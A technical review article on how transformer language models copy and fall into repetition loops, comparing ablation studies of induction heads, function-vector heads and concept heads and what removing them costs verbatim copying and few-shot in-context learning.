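# What suppressing repetition circuits costs in-context learning

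## How language models copy, loop and learn from examples

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Much of its usefulness depends on in-context learning, which means using material in the prompt to do a task without any change to the network's weights. This includes copying. For example, a model that continues a biography has to reuse the subject's name, and a model that quotes a contract has to reproduce the clause exactly. But a model can also copy too much and fall into an unwanted loop, repeating the same word or passage again and again. Researchers have tried to stop loops by removing or weakening the components that copy earlier text, but useful copying may depend on those same components.

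*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives a prompt that the model should answer by copying: "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:". The solved example pairs a list with its first word, so the correct continuation is "pen", which is already in the prompt. This is a few-shot task, in which a few solved examples (here only one) are followed by a new case.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) show an example of a loop in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They gave a 750-million-parameter model a passage about a lunar crater and used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. After a sentence on the crater's age, the model produced "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then kept repeating that sentence. Human writers almost never do this. In Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles used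 to train the model, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a loop as text in which, from some position T onward, every token equals the token n places later, where n is the length of the cycle. They cut 16,000 human sentences to their first 50 characters and had models from the open Pythia family continue them using greedy decoding. The continuation repeated itself in 82% of cases. Because this figure comes from greedy decoding on base models from 2023, it doesn't indicate how often a current chat assistant loops.

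### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

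Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. For the token at position i, a head assigns a weight A(i, j) to every position j up to i. The weights sum to one, and the head's output is

h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W · x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j and W is a learned matrix that fixes what the head carries across. The source of the information and its content are separate computations, and an experimenter can disable either one. Feed-forward neurons, by contrast, work on one position at a time. Some of them, the repetition neurons, are much more active after a text starts repeating than before, and researchers find them by comparing the two stretches.

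After the last layer, another matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Because the stream is a sum, each head and neuron makes its own direct contribution to a token's logit (a normalising step rescales the total). Taking a head out removes that contribution but also changes the input to every later layer, so researchers have to run the altered model to learn the full effect.

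### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found the best-understood copying mechanism in small transformers with two layers of attention and no feed-forward neurons. It completes the pattern A B … A with B and needs two attention heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where A is "cat" and B is "sat".

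1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now holds its own identity and also a record that "cat" came before it.
2. In a later layer, at the second "cat", the induction head compares the current token with those records of preceding tokens. The match is at "sat", so most of the attention weight goes there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "sat" into the residual stream at the second "cat", in a form that raises the logit of "sat".

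This works because of the one-place shift in the first step. Without it, the head would match "cat" with the earlier "cat", copy from there, and only promote "cat" again. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

Elhage and colleagues showed that induction heads work on sequences of random tokens, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the meaning of the words. Olsson and colleagues based their definition on that test. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

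Most later studies measure the first half of the definition with a prefix-matching score. The input is a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same sequence again, so position s + i holds the same token as position i. A head's score is the average, over the repeated stretch, of A(s + i, i + 1), the attention it gives to the token after the earlier occurrence. A score of 1 would mean that all of the head's attention goes to the position induction requires.

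Whether this score alone can identify induction heads is debatable. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends using it alone because the copying score distinguishes poorly between heads. When Bansal and colleagues (2023) pruned heads in ascending order of copying score, the model's copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first head removed, which suggests that nearly all heads copy a little. But Şahin and colleagues found that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in an ordinarily trained model lowered the logit of the correct token. A study that removes the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores may therefore remove some that work against copying.

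### From copying to looping

The same three steps can keep a loop running. Consider a phrase of three different tokens, P Q R. When the phrase has appeared once, R has no earlier occurrence for the circuit to match, so the circuit doesn't favor any next token. Suppose the model happens to produce P again. Q followed the first P, so the circuit raises the logit of Q, and then that of R in the same way. The second R now matches the first, which P followed, so the circuit promotes P and the phrase starts again. Each further pass adds another matching occurrence.

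Xu and colleagues measured how repetition changes token probabilities, without examining attention heads. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love". One earlier occurrence of the sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. As they repeated a sentence up to 100 times, the probability rose almost steadily before levelling off, a pattern they call self-reinforcement. It rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding generates such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so readily.

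Larger models show the same effect, if anything more strongly. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" in LLaMA-7B from 0.03 to almost 1. In models of up to 65 billion parameters, the probability of even random token strings came close to 1 after ten repeats. The effect also occurs in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on two models that listen and talk at once. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple" into a conversation, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds.

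But the strict A B … A circuit can't be the only mechanism. Yan and colleagues also kept just two tokens fixed in each repeated sentence and randomised the rest. When the two were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within a few repetitions. It still rose to about 0.2 when random tokens separated them, which a circuit that matches only the immediately preceding token can't explain.

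Mahaut and Franzon found similar evidence inside Pythia-1.4B. They compared loops that arose after ordinary sentences with loops they had induced by showing the model a sequence twice, and estimated how strongly each head favoured the token that continued the cycle. Two heads took part in both kinds of loop. In the spontaneous loops, their contribution rose abruptly at the second cycle, when the text first contained two identical sequences, which fits the P Q R account well. But their contribution then declined, and nearly every other head also slightly favoured repetition in these loops. An induction-like process may therefore establish a loop without being what sustains it later.

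Researchers also disagree about why models learn to loop. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts the explanation that repetitive training text produces repetitive output with the explanation that the cause lies in the trained network. The two are hard to separate because the causal experiments so far have trained only a few models, each with a single recipe.

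### Three abilities under one name

Researchers use "in-context learning" for at least two measurements, accuracy on few-shot tasks and the drop in prediction error as the context gets longer. Olsson and colleagues prefer the second, which they compute by comparing the error at the 500th token of a text with the error at the 50th. They hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in this sense. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, where it included ablations, but as only correlational for large models.

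Both measurements mix abilities that can come apart. It helps to keep three of them separate.

Verbatim copying reproduces tokens from the context exactly, as when a name returns or a random string repeats. The induction circuit suffices for it.

Recognising an abstract pattern is harder than literal matching. In the earlier example, "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the current token is the colon and "foil" came after the previous colon, so the strict circuit wrongly promotes "foil". The correct answer, "pen", is also in the prompt, but to find it the model has to infer the rule (take the first word of the list) and apply it to the new list.

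In the third case the model must supply an answer that isn't in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" it must infer that the task is naming capitals and then produce "Cairo" from what it learned in training. Translation from a few examples is similar. Şahin and colleagues, following Todd and colleagues (2024), call these tasks abstractive and tasks like the "pen" prompt extractive.

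Olsson and colleagues thought one mechanism might explain all of this if it matched loosely. A head that finds something similar to A, and promotes something similar to what followed that match, could translate word by word. It would match an English word with its French counterpart and promote the counterpart of the next word. They observed heads in large models that behaved this way on translation, but could not show the mechanism.

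Later work has mostly found that different circuits handle different parts of in-context learning. Todd and colleagues identified function-vector heads, whose output summarises the task shown in the examples. According to Şahin and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that these heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot tasks, and Feucht and colleagues (2025) found separate circuits that copy whole concepts and matter more than ordinary induction for translation. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced four separate circuits for in-context prediction in a two-layer transformer, including the induction circuit. Şahin and colleagues also trained a model in a way that suppressed verbatim copying, and its average accuracy on abstractive tasks stayed close to that of an ordinarily trained model (19.5% against 20.6%), though both scores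 are low.

If verbatim copying runs through induction heads and task inference through function-vector heads, disabling the induction heads should stop the copying but leave the model able to infer a task, such as naming the capital of Egypt. But the parts overlap. Previous-token heads, which feed the induction circuit, also seem to help assemble words from their pieces, so damaging them would impair much more than copying. Yin and Steinhardt also found correlational evidence that some function-vector heads start out in training as heads with high prefix-matching scores.

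The other complication is that few-shot tasks use copying in ways that are easy to miss. Yan and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B on multiple-choice questions. Blanking out the questions and the option text in the solved examples did not weaken the model's tendency to answer with A, B, C or D, but rewording the option names and the "Answer:" marker weakened it greatly. The repeated format kept the output within the permitted answers. A model that had lost its copying might still infer the right answer but fail to give it in the right form, and a scorer would record that as a lost ability.

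### Ways of suppressing a component

Ablation means disabling a component to see what changes. Descaling is a milder relative, and studies of repetition use several versions of both.

- Zeroing an output replaces a head's h(i), or a neuron's activation, with 0. Nothing the component computes reaches the residual stream.
- Zeroing attention weights sets A(i, j) to 0 for chosen pairs of positions, so the head cannot use a particular earlier token but can still carry information from others. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Crosbie and Shutova (2025) that used such attention knockouts on induction heads.
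- Descaling multiplies the output by a factor α between 0 and 1. The component keeps working at reduced volume.
- Subtracting a latent changes the activations directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that splits a model's activations into many directions, and each direction is a latent. If a latent with direction d has strength f at some position, the experimenter replaces x with x − f·d, which removes that direction's share and leaves everything else.

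*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes loops to induction heads that dominate the logits and drown out the other heads. The paper is a preprint, and the author withdrew its latest version in December 2025. If its explanation is right, the induction heads need descaling, and there is no reason to delete them.

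The results of these operations are hard to interpret without a control. If zeroing 100 chosen neurons ends a fifth of a model's loops, zeroing any other 100 might have done the same. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so a small disturbance anywhere in the model can change which token that is, and with it the rest of the text. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, therefore ran the same intervention on equal numbers of randomly selected neurons, and *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) compares its repetition latents with randomly selected ones. Removing induction heads requires the same kind of control. A fall in few-shot accuracy is evidence about induction only to the extent that it exceeds the fall from removing random heads, ideally from the same layers, since damage in an early layer affects every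 layer after it.

Zeroing a head's output also gives the later layers input unlike any in training. Over ordinary text the output generally does not average to zero, and the later layers have adjusted in training to its average. Setting it to zero removes this constant background as well as the information the head carried, so any change in the model's behavior may be a reaction to the unfamiliar input rather than to the missing information. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over many texts, which removes the information and keeps the background. Şahin and colleagues used this method to measure what individual heads contribute. Zero is probably a less unusual value for a feed-forward neuron, since most neurons have outputs near zero on most tokens.

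It is uncertain how much this matters for loops, but Hiraoka and Inui found suggestive evidence when they ran their experiment in reverse, adding 1.0 to neuron activations in texts that did not repeat. Raising the activations of repetition neurons produced loops, as they expected, but doing the same to random neurons also produced many, though fewer. They suggest unstable hidden states as a cause. This evidence is indirect because they raised activations instead of zeroing them. Still, if a disturbed model tends to repeat itself, a crude ablation of a copying component could cause new loops and hide any benefit of removing it.

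### The two measurements

The first measurement is how many loops the intervention removes. This requires collecting texts that loop without the intervention, then counting how many still loop with it and how many still loop when it is applied to random components instead. The result depends on how a loop is defined. Hiraoka and Inui count a text if the same ten tokens appear three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, so they miss cycles longer than about 45 tokens. Mahaut and Franzon counted a single repetition when they tested the effect of sampling. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable, and neither method distinguishes a text that was fixed from one that stopped repeating because it turned into nonsense.

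For that reason many studies also report perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text (lower is better). Perplexity is a useful check for general damage but a weak substitute for the second measurement, how much useful copying remains. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data could be predicted from an earlier matching pair of tokens. Lost copying will therefore raise perplexity on ordinary text, but one average is not enough to tell whether the model can no longer copy names reliably or has become slightly worse at everything.

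Measuring how an ablation affects in-context learning requires a separate test for each ability. Repeated random strings or recurring names test verbatim copying, extractive tasks test abstract patterns, and abstractive tasks test inference. Many abstractive tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the solved examples and a model can score by copying it. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never contained the answer, their ordinary model's average accuracy over 34 tasks fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. Without this precaution, an ablation that removed only copying could lower accuracy by those 5.5 points and appear to have damaged task inference.

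Both measurements also have to come from the same model at the same intervention strength. A descaling factor mild enough to leave names intact may be too mild to break a loop, and separate experiments on loops at α = 0.2 and few-shot tasks at α = 0.8 would not reveal this.

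## What few-shot tasks lose when attention heads are removed

Researchers first linked induction heads to in-context learning through Olsson and colleagues' preferred measure, the drop in a model's loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. Early in training, the drop was less than 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It then grew abruptly to about 0.4 nats, during the same short period in which induction heads formed, and stayed there for the rest of training. A drop of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

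Most of the changes in that stretch involved repeated text. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing "Dursleys", a recurring name, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The measure therefore gives a lot of weight to repeated names and phrases. Its value was also nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, and it's hard to believe they are equally good at inferring a task from examples.

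To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from trained models and measured the gap again. In attention-only models of up to six layers, induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning measured this way. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward layers. For those models, Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence that induction heads produce most of it only suggestive, because attention and feed-forward layers could also produce it jointly. Removing one head at a time can understate a head's importance if another head does the same job.

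Removing most of the other heads instead raised the measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues warned that this was not an improvement, because a model damaged elsewhere has more left to gain from context. In a hypothetical example, an ablation raises the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.4 nats and the loss at the 500th from 2.6 to 2.8. The model predicts worse at both positions, but the gap between them grows from 0.4 to 0.6.

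Olsson and colleagues came closest to studying few-shot tasks when they examined the attention of individual heads in their 13-billion-parameter model. They wrote lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit encodes whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One head with a high prefix-matching score put about 65% of its attention from the colons on the correct positions in earlier lines of the same type. But they only observed this head, so they could not tell whether the model needed it to label the lines.

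### Removing induction heads from Llama and InternLM

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2025) tested the effect of removing induction heads from two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They fed each model 50 random tokens repeated four times and ranked all the heads by prefix-matching score. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98. They then removed the top 1% or 3% of heads by mean ablation, using averages taken over ordinary English sentences. This meant removing about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B and about 23 or 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

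The tasks were designed so that a model could not solve them from its training alone. In one, the model had to label four-letter strings "Foo" if they alternated two letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random (Z E W F). Two similar tasks used strings like V D D D and X B V B X. Other tasks used word pairs. In the two-class version, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". A harder version had four classes and four labels. In the two-class version, no solved example shared a word with the new case. A model asked to label "mango shark" was never shown "mango monkey: Foo", so it could not get the answer by matching the word "mango".

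For each new case, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels and took the most probable one as the model's answer, so a model that could no longer produce the answer format could still get a perfect score. This addresses the concern, raised by Yan and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, that an ablation might damage the format of the answer but leave the inference intact.

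The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the tasks. Guessing would score about 50% with two classes and 25% with four. The last column shows results from an attention-knockout test, described below.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Top 3% knocked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, alternating letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
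| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 2 classes, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 4 classes, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 | 45.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, alternating letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, 2 classes, 10 examples | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 83.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, 4 classes, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 | 37.4 |

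Removing about ten heads cost Llama-3-8B 31.6 points on the alternating letters, which is the "up to ~32%" in the paper's abstract. Removing random heads cost 5.4 points, so roughly 26 points are specific to the heads with high prefix-matching scores. With 3% of heads gone, Llama-3-8B was within three points of guessing on all three letter tasks. The two-class word pairs survived the loss of 1% of heads almost intact but fell by 30.0 and 32.2 points at 3%. (The paper's text puts this loss at up to 18.3 points, but in its own table that figure belongs to the knockout test.)

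InternLM2-20B lost less on the letter tasks, and removing three times as many heads made little further difference to most of them. But on the four-class word pairs, it lost 36.0 and 25.6 points in the larger ablation, compared with 4.2 and 5.8 when random heads were removed. Because of the controls, these results are the strongest evidence that few-shot performance can depend on a handful of heads chosen by prefix-matching score, and they come from models large enough to be useful.

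Results on ordinary language tasks were less uniform. On seven standard classification sets, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much adding ten examples to the prompt improved performance, and what share of that gain each ablation removed. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of heads erased 63.8% of the gain on judging whether a sentence is subjective, while removing random heads erased 11.8%. On sentiment analysis, removing the top 1% erased 113%, meaning the damaged model did worse with ten examples than with none. These percentages are shares of the gain, so where ten examples add only a few points of accuracy, losing the whole gain lowers accuracy by only those few points.

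Hate-speech detection was an exception, because removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B did not reduce the gain from examples much more than removing random heads did. The comparison excluded one task for Llama and two for InternLM because examples had not helped the intact model.

When the labels "Yes" and "No" are replaced with "Foo" and "Bar", a model can't rely on their meaning and has to learn from the examples which label goes with what. Llama-3-8B still did better than chance on three of the seven sets with these labels, and removing 1% of heads then lowered its performance by about 20% on each. Removing 3% didn't lower it further, so the heads responsible are probably among those with the very highest scores.

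A distinction from Pan and colleagues (2023) helps explain this. Task recognition means working out which labels are possible, and task learning means working out which inputs go with which label. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports, based on ablations and altered prompts, that different heads specialise in the two. Crosbie and Shutova's scoring gave the model the set of labels, so their letter and word-pair tasks measured task learning almost exclusively. An induction-like mechanism should help most with task learning, because the answer is always somewhere in the prompt and the model can find it by looking for a similar example and copying its label.

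### What the knockout test adds

Removing a head can show that the model depends on it, but not what the head does. Crosbie and Shutova therefore left the heads running and blocked only the attention that induction would require. They stopped each token from attending to any token that directly followed an earlier token of the same category. For example, a fruit could not attend to the animals that followed earlier fruits, and the final colon could not attend to any of the example labels, since each label followed a colon. For the letter tasks, they applied the block only to labels, colons and line breaks.

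In Llama-3-8B, blocking the heads did nearly as much damage as removing them in most settings. The main exception was the two-class word pairs with ten examples, where blocking lowered scores by 17 to 18 points, compared with 30 to 32 for removal. InternLM2-20B did worse with the heads blocked than with them removed in every setting.

Partly disabling a head can be worse than deleting it, probably because attention weights have to sum to one. If a head can't put weight on the labels, that weight goes to other positions, and the head copies irrelevant information from them. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes an ablation experiment on models of up to one billion parameters that zeroes the heads' outputs but leaves their attention weights unchanged, partly to avoid this redistribution.

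The knockout supports the claim that these heads work by reading the labels of earlier examples. It is weaker evidence that they work by induction, because a head that collected the labels to build a summary of the task would lose its input in the same way. Crosbie and Shutova note that a high prefix-matching score is only a proxy for being an induction head, and that their experiments can't exclude other mechanisms.

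### Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads and found that function-vector heads matter more. Function-vector heads produce a summary of the task, and adding this summary to a model's activations can make it perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples. The study covered twelve models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

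They scored induction heads much as Crosbie and Shutova did, by their attention on repeated random tokens. They identified function-vector heads with a causal test from Todd and colleagues, which uses tasks such as naming capitals.

1. Run many prompts with correct examples, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing", and average the head's output over them. The individual countries largely cancel out, and what the prompts have in common, the task, remains. Call this average ā.
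2. Shuffle the answers in a new prompt, so that it reads "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:". The examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by ā, and see how much more probable "Cairo" becomes.

The score of a head is the difference between the two runs,

S = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

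averaged over prompts and tasks. A high score means that this head can restore a good part of the task by itself. The test doesn't look at attention at all, so a head could in principle score highly on both measures.

Few heads rank at the top on both the induction (prefix-matching) score and the function-vector score. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads on each score and found no overlap in seven of the twelve models and an overlap of 5–15% in the rest. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is one to three heads out of about twenty. Function-vector heads also tend to sit slightly deeper. But the two scores are related: the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score. A researcher who removes enough heads in order of prefix-matching score will therefore start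 to remove function-vector heads as well.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads, again by mean ablation, and averaged accuracy over 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples each. They tested the removals on different tasks from the ones they used to find function-vector heads. They first removed heads in order of score. Removing function-vector heads did the most damage, and the gap was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads did less damage, but still more than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova.

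They then repeated the experiment, but when removing induction heads they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when removing function-vector heads they skipped the top 2% for induction. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters. The pattern held when they replaced each removed head's output with zero or with another head's output instead of the mean.

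Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and this measure gave a different ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that their results differ from those of Olsson and colleagues mostly because the two groups used different measures. This is convincing, since removing the same heads from the same model can leave few-shot accuracy almost unchanged while reducing the benefit of a longer text.

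Yin and Steinhardt explain the earlier few-shot results by overlap. If some of the heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed also carried task summaries, the losses would appear to come from induction when they came from function vectors. It is less clear how much of the effect this explains. Crosbie and Shutova got a 26-point effect beyond the random control after removing only the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B, a model that Yin and Steinhardt did not test. In the seven models with no overlap in the top 2%, the safeguard changes nothing until more than 2% of heads are removed. So for overlap to explain the result, Llama-3-8B would need at least one or two function-vector heads among its ten or so strongest induction heads, and the letter tasks would have to depend on them heavily. This is possible but would need measuring. In two models, including Llama-3-8B, Feucht and colleagues found one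 head that scored far above the rest both as a function-vector head and at copying whole words.

Because the safeguard protects any head that does both jobs, the experiment never removes such heads as induction heads and doesn't measure what their induction behavior may contribute to few-shot tasks. The experiment therefore shows that heads that do induction and little else are mostly dispensable for these tasks in models above a billion parameters, not that induction doesn't matter.

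### How the two kinds of head develop

The correlation between the scores may come from training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through saved checkpoints. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended with strong function-vector scores had started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head.

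One explanation is that a model first learns to copy through induction, which helps it learn the more useful function-vector mechanism, and some heads then switch from one to the other. This fits the timing, since few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did. But it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that did not have high induction scores at any checkpoint.

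Yin and Steinhardt also consider that a function-vector head may do induction plus something else, and that its induction score falls only because its attention becomes more varied. They think this explanation is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does serious damage. If function vectors depended on induction inside the same head, removing those heads should do less damage.

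If induction heads matter only because they help function-vector heads form, removing them from a finished model might do little harm. Preventing them during training could do much more, because the function-vector heads might never form. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to test this. The model that Şahin and colleagues trained to copy less had near-normal accuracy on abstractive tasks, which is some evidence that strong verbatim copying isn't strictly required.

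### Copying tokens and copying words

Yin and Steinhardt's tasks call for short answers, so they can't show what happens when a model has to reproduce a passage exactly. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They looked for heads that copy whole words, because a head that copies one token at a time is of little use in translation. The word "waxwing", for example, can be three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing", and its counterpart in another language may have a different number.

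Feucht and colleagues tested heads by looking one token further ahead than usual. They wrote a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the random string, so that an induction mechanism would predict "waxwing" next. They took a head's output at that point and inserted it into a second prompt with a different first half and no "waxwing" to copy. This should make "w" more likely if the head carries only the next token, and should also make "ax" more likely one step later if it carries the whole word. They ranked heads by this second effect and called the top ones concept induction heads. They ranked token induction heads by how much they promoted the very next token in a purely random string.

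The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", token heads attend mainly to "window", the next token, while concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning. The two scores were negatively correlated in three of the four models and uncorrelated in the fourth, Llama-3-8B, though a few heads act as both kinds.

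Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head by mean ablation and tested the models on list completion. Each prompt contained ten numbered words followed by a second list with nine entries, and the model had to supply the tenth. Depending on the task, the second list held English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions, exact copies, or exact copies of random tokens.

In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads destroyed the copying of random tokens but did not harm translation, synonyms or antonyms. Removing concept heads did the reverse. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, because it can copy "hospital" either piece by piece or as a word it knows. Each ablation acts as a control for the other. If removing token heads had damaged the model generally, translation should have suffered too.

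The separation was less clean in OLMo-2-7B, where removing concept heads also hurt the copying of random tokens, and in Pythia-6.9B, where removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others trained on at least 2 trillion, and suggest that its two routes may not have fully separated. If so, findings from Pythia could overstate what a model trained on more data would lose. Pythia is a common choice for this research because its training checkpoints are public, and seven of Yin and Steinhardt's twelve models belong to that family.

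Removing concept heads damaged translation less for French words that are a single token than for those split into several, so token heads may help with meaning when a word is one token.

### Paraphrasing instead of quoting

Feucht and colleagues also asked the damaged models to copy whole sentences. They showed each model a sentence twice and let it begin a third time. With 32 token heads removed, about 3% of the total, Llama-2-7B started to paraphrase and kept the gist but not the exact wording. In one copy, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", dropped the phrase "not without pleasure", and moved the "opalescent light" to the end.

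The same thing happened with computer code. Of the four models given a short Python loop that collects every other item from a list, only Llama-3-8B rewrote it correctly, in one line. Llama-2-7B also wrote a one-line program, but it did something different from the loop. This kind of error is harder to catch than gibberish because the output looks fluent and plausible.

These are single examples, and Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying. That was too many for Pythia-6.9B, so they removed only 16 and gave the model a longer start to get it to copy at all faithfully. With word lists, Llama-3-8B copied the words but left out the numbering, and Llama-2-7B wrote sentences around them. Pythia-6.9B wrote "English-French dictionary" on line after line, so a model can still loop after losing token heads.

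Perplexity could easily miss this kind of damage, and so could an average over few-shot tasks if a model can solve most of them through meaning.

### How translation uses both kinds of summary

In both Llama models, the top concept head was also the top function-vector head, by a large margin. But the correlation between the two roles across all heads is weak, and Feucht and colleagues found a way to separate them, so concept heads and function-vector heads may not be the same kind of head.

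Moving the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt made Llama-2-7B produce the Chinese word for "child", which changed the meaning of the output but not its language. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model translate the original German word into English instead of Russian. This language switch depended on the languages involved, and moving function-vector head outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one didn't switch the output to Italian.

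A model that translates from examples needs function-vector heads to identify the task and concept heads to carry the particular word, so removing either group lowers translation accuracy. In any ablation, equal losses on a task don't show that two groups of heads have the same function. A fall in few-shot accuracy also doesn't show that the removed heads infer tasks, because they may only carry the content that the task is applied to.

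### Whether the studies conflict

Crosbie and Shutova call induction heads essential for few-shot learning, but Yin and Steinhardt find that removing them has little effect. Much of this disagreement disappears when the three abilities are considered separately.

The evidence on verbatim copying is consistent. Feucht and colleagues show that models need token induction heads to reproduce random tokens, and that when enough of these heads are removed, models begin to paraphrase even meaningful text. Yin and Steinhardt's results don't contradict this. They find that induction heads matter for the benefit models get from a longer text, and much of that benefit comes from recurring names and phrases.

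Abstractive tasks, where the answer isn't in the prompt, depend mostly on function-vector heads and concept heads. In Yin and Steinhardt's study, 32 of the 45 tasks count as abstractive, so averages over all the tasks mainly reflect abstractive performance. Feucht and colleagues, who use a different method of finding heads, also conclude that abstractive tasks depend mostly on these heads, at least for translation, synonyms and antonyms in the three better-trained models.

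The dispute is over tasks where the model must recognise abstract patterns and the answers are in the prompt, such as the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks. Crosbie and Shutova found large losses on these tasks, with good controls. Yin and Steinhardt included some similar tasks, such as picking the first word of a list, but theirs mostly use familiar relations and real words. A model that already knows what a capital is only has to recognise the task, whereas one that has never seen alternating letters labelled "Foo" has to work out the rule from the examples, and may well do so by comparing the new case with earlier ones and copying a label. Running the letter tasks on Llama-3-8B with its top function-vector heads protected could settle the dispute. If the losses remained, induction-like matching would be necessary for learning arbitrary labels. If they vanished, Yin and Steinhardt's explanation would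 cover this case too.

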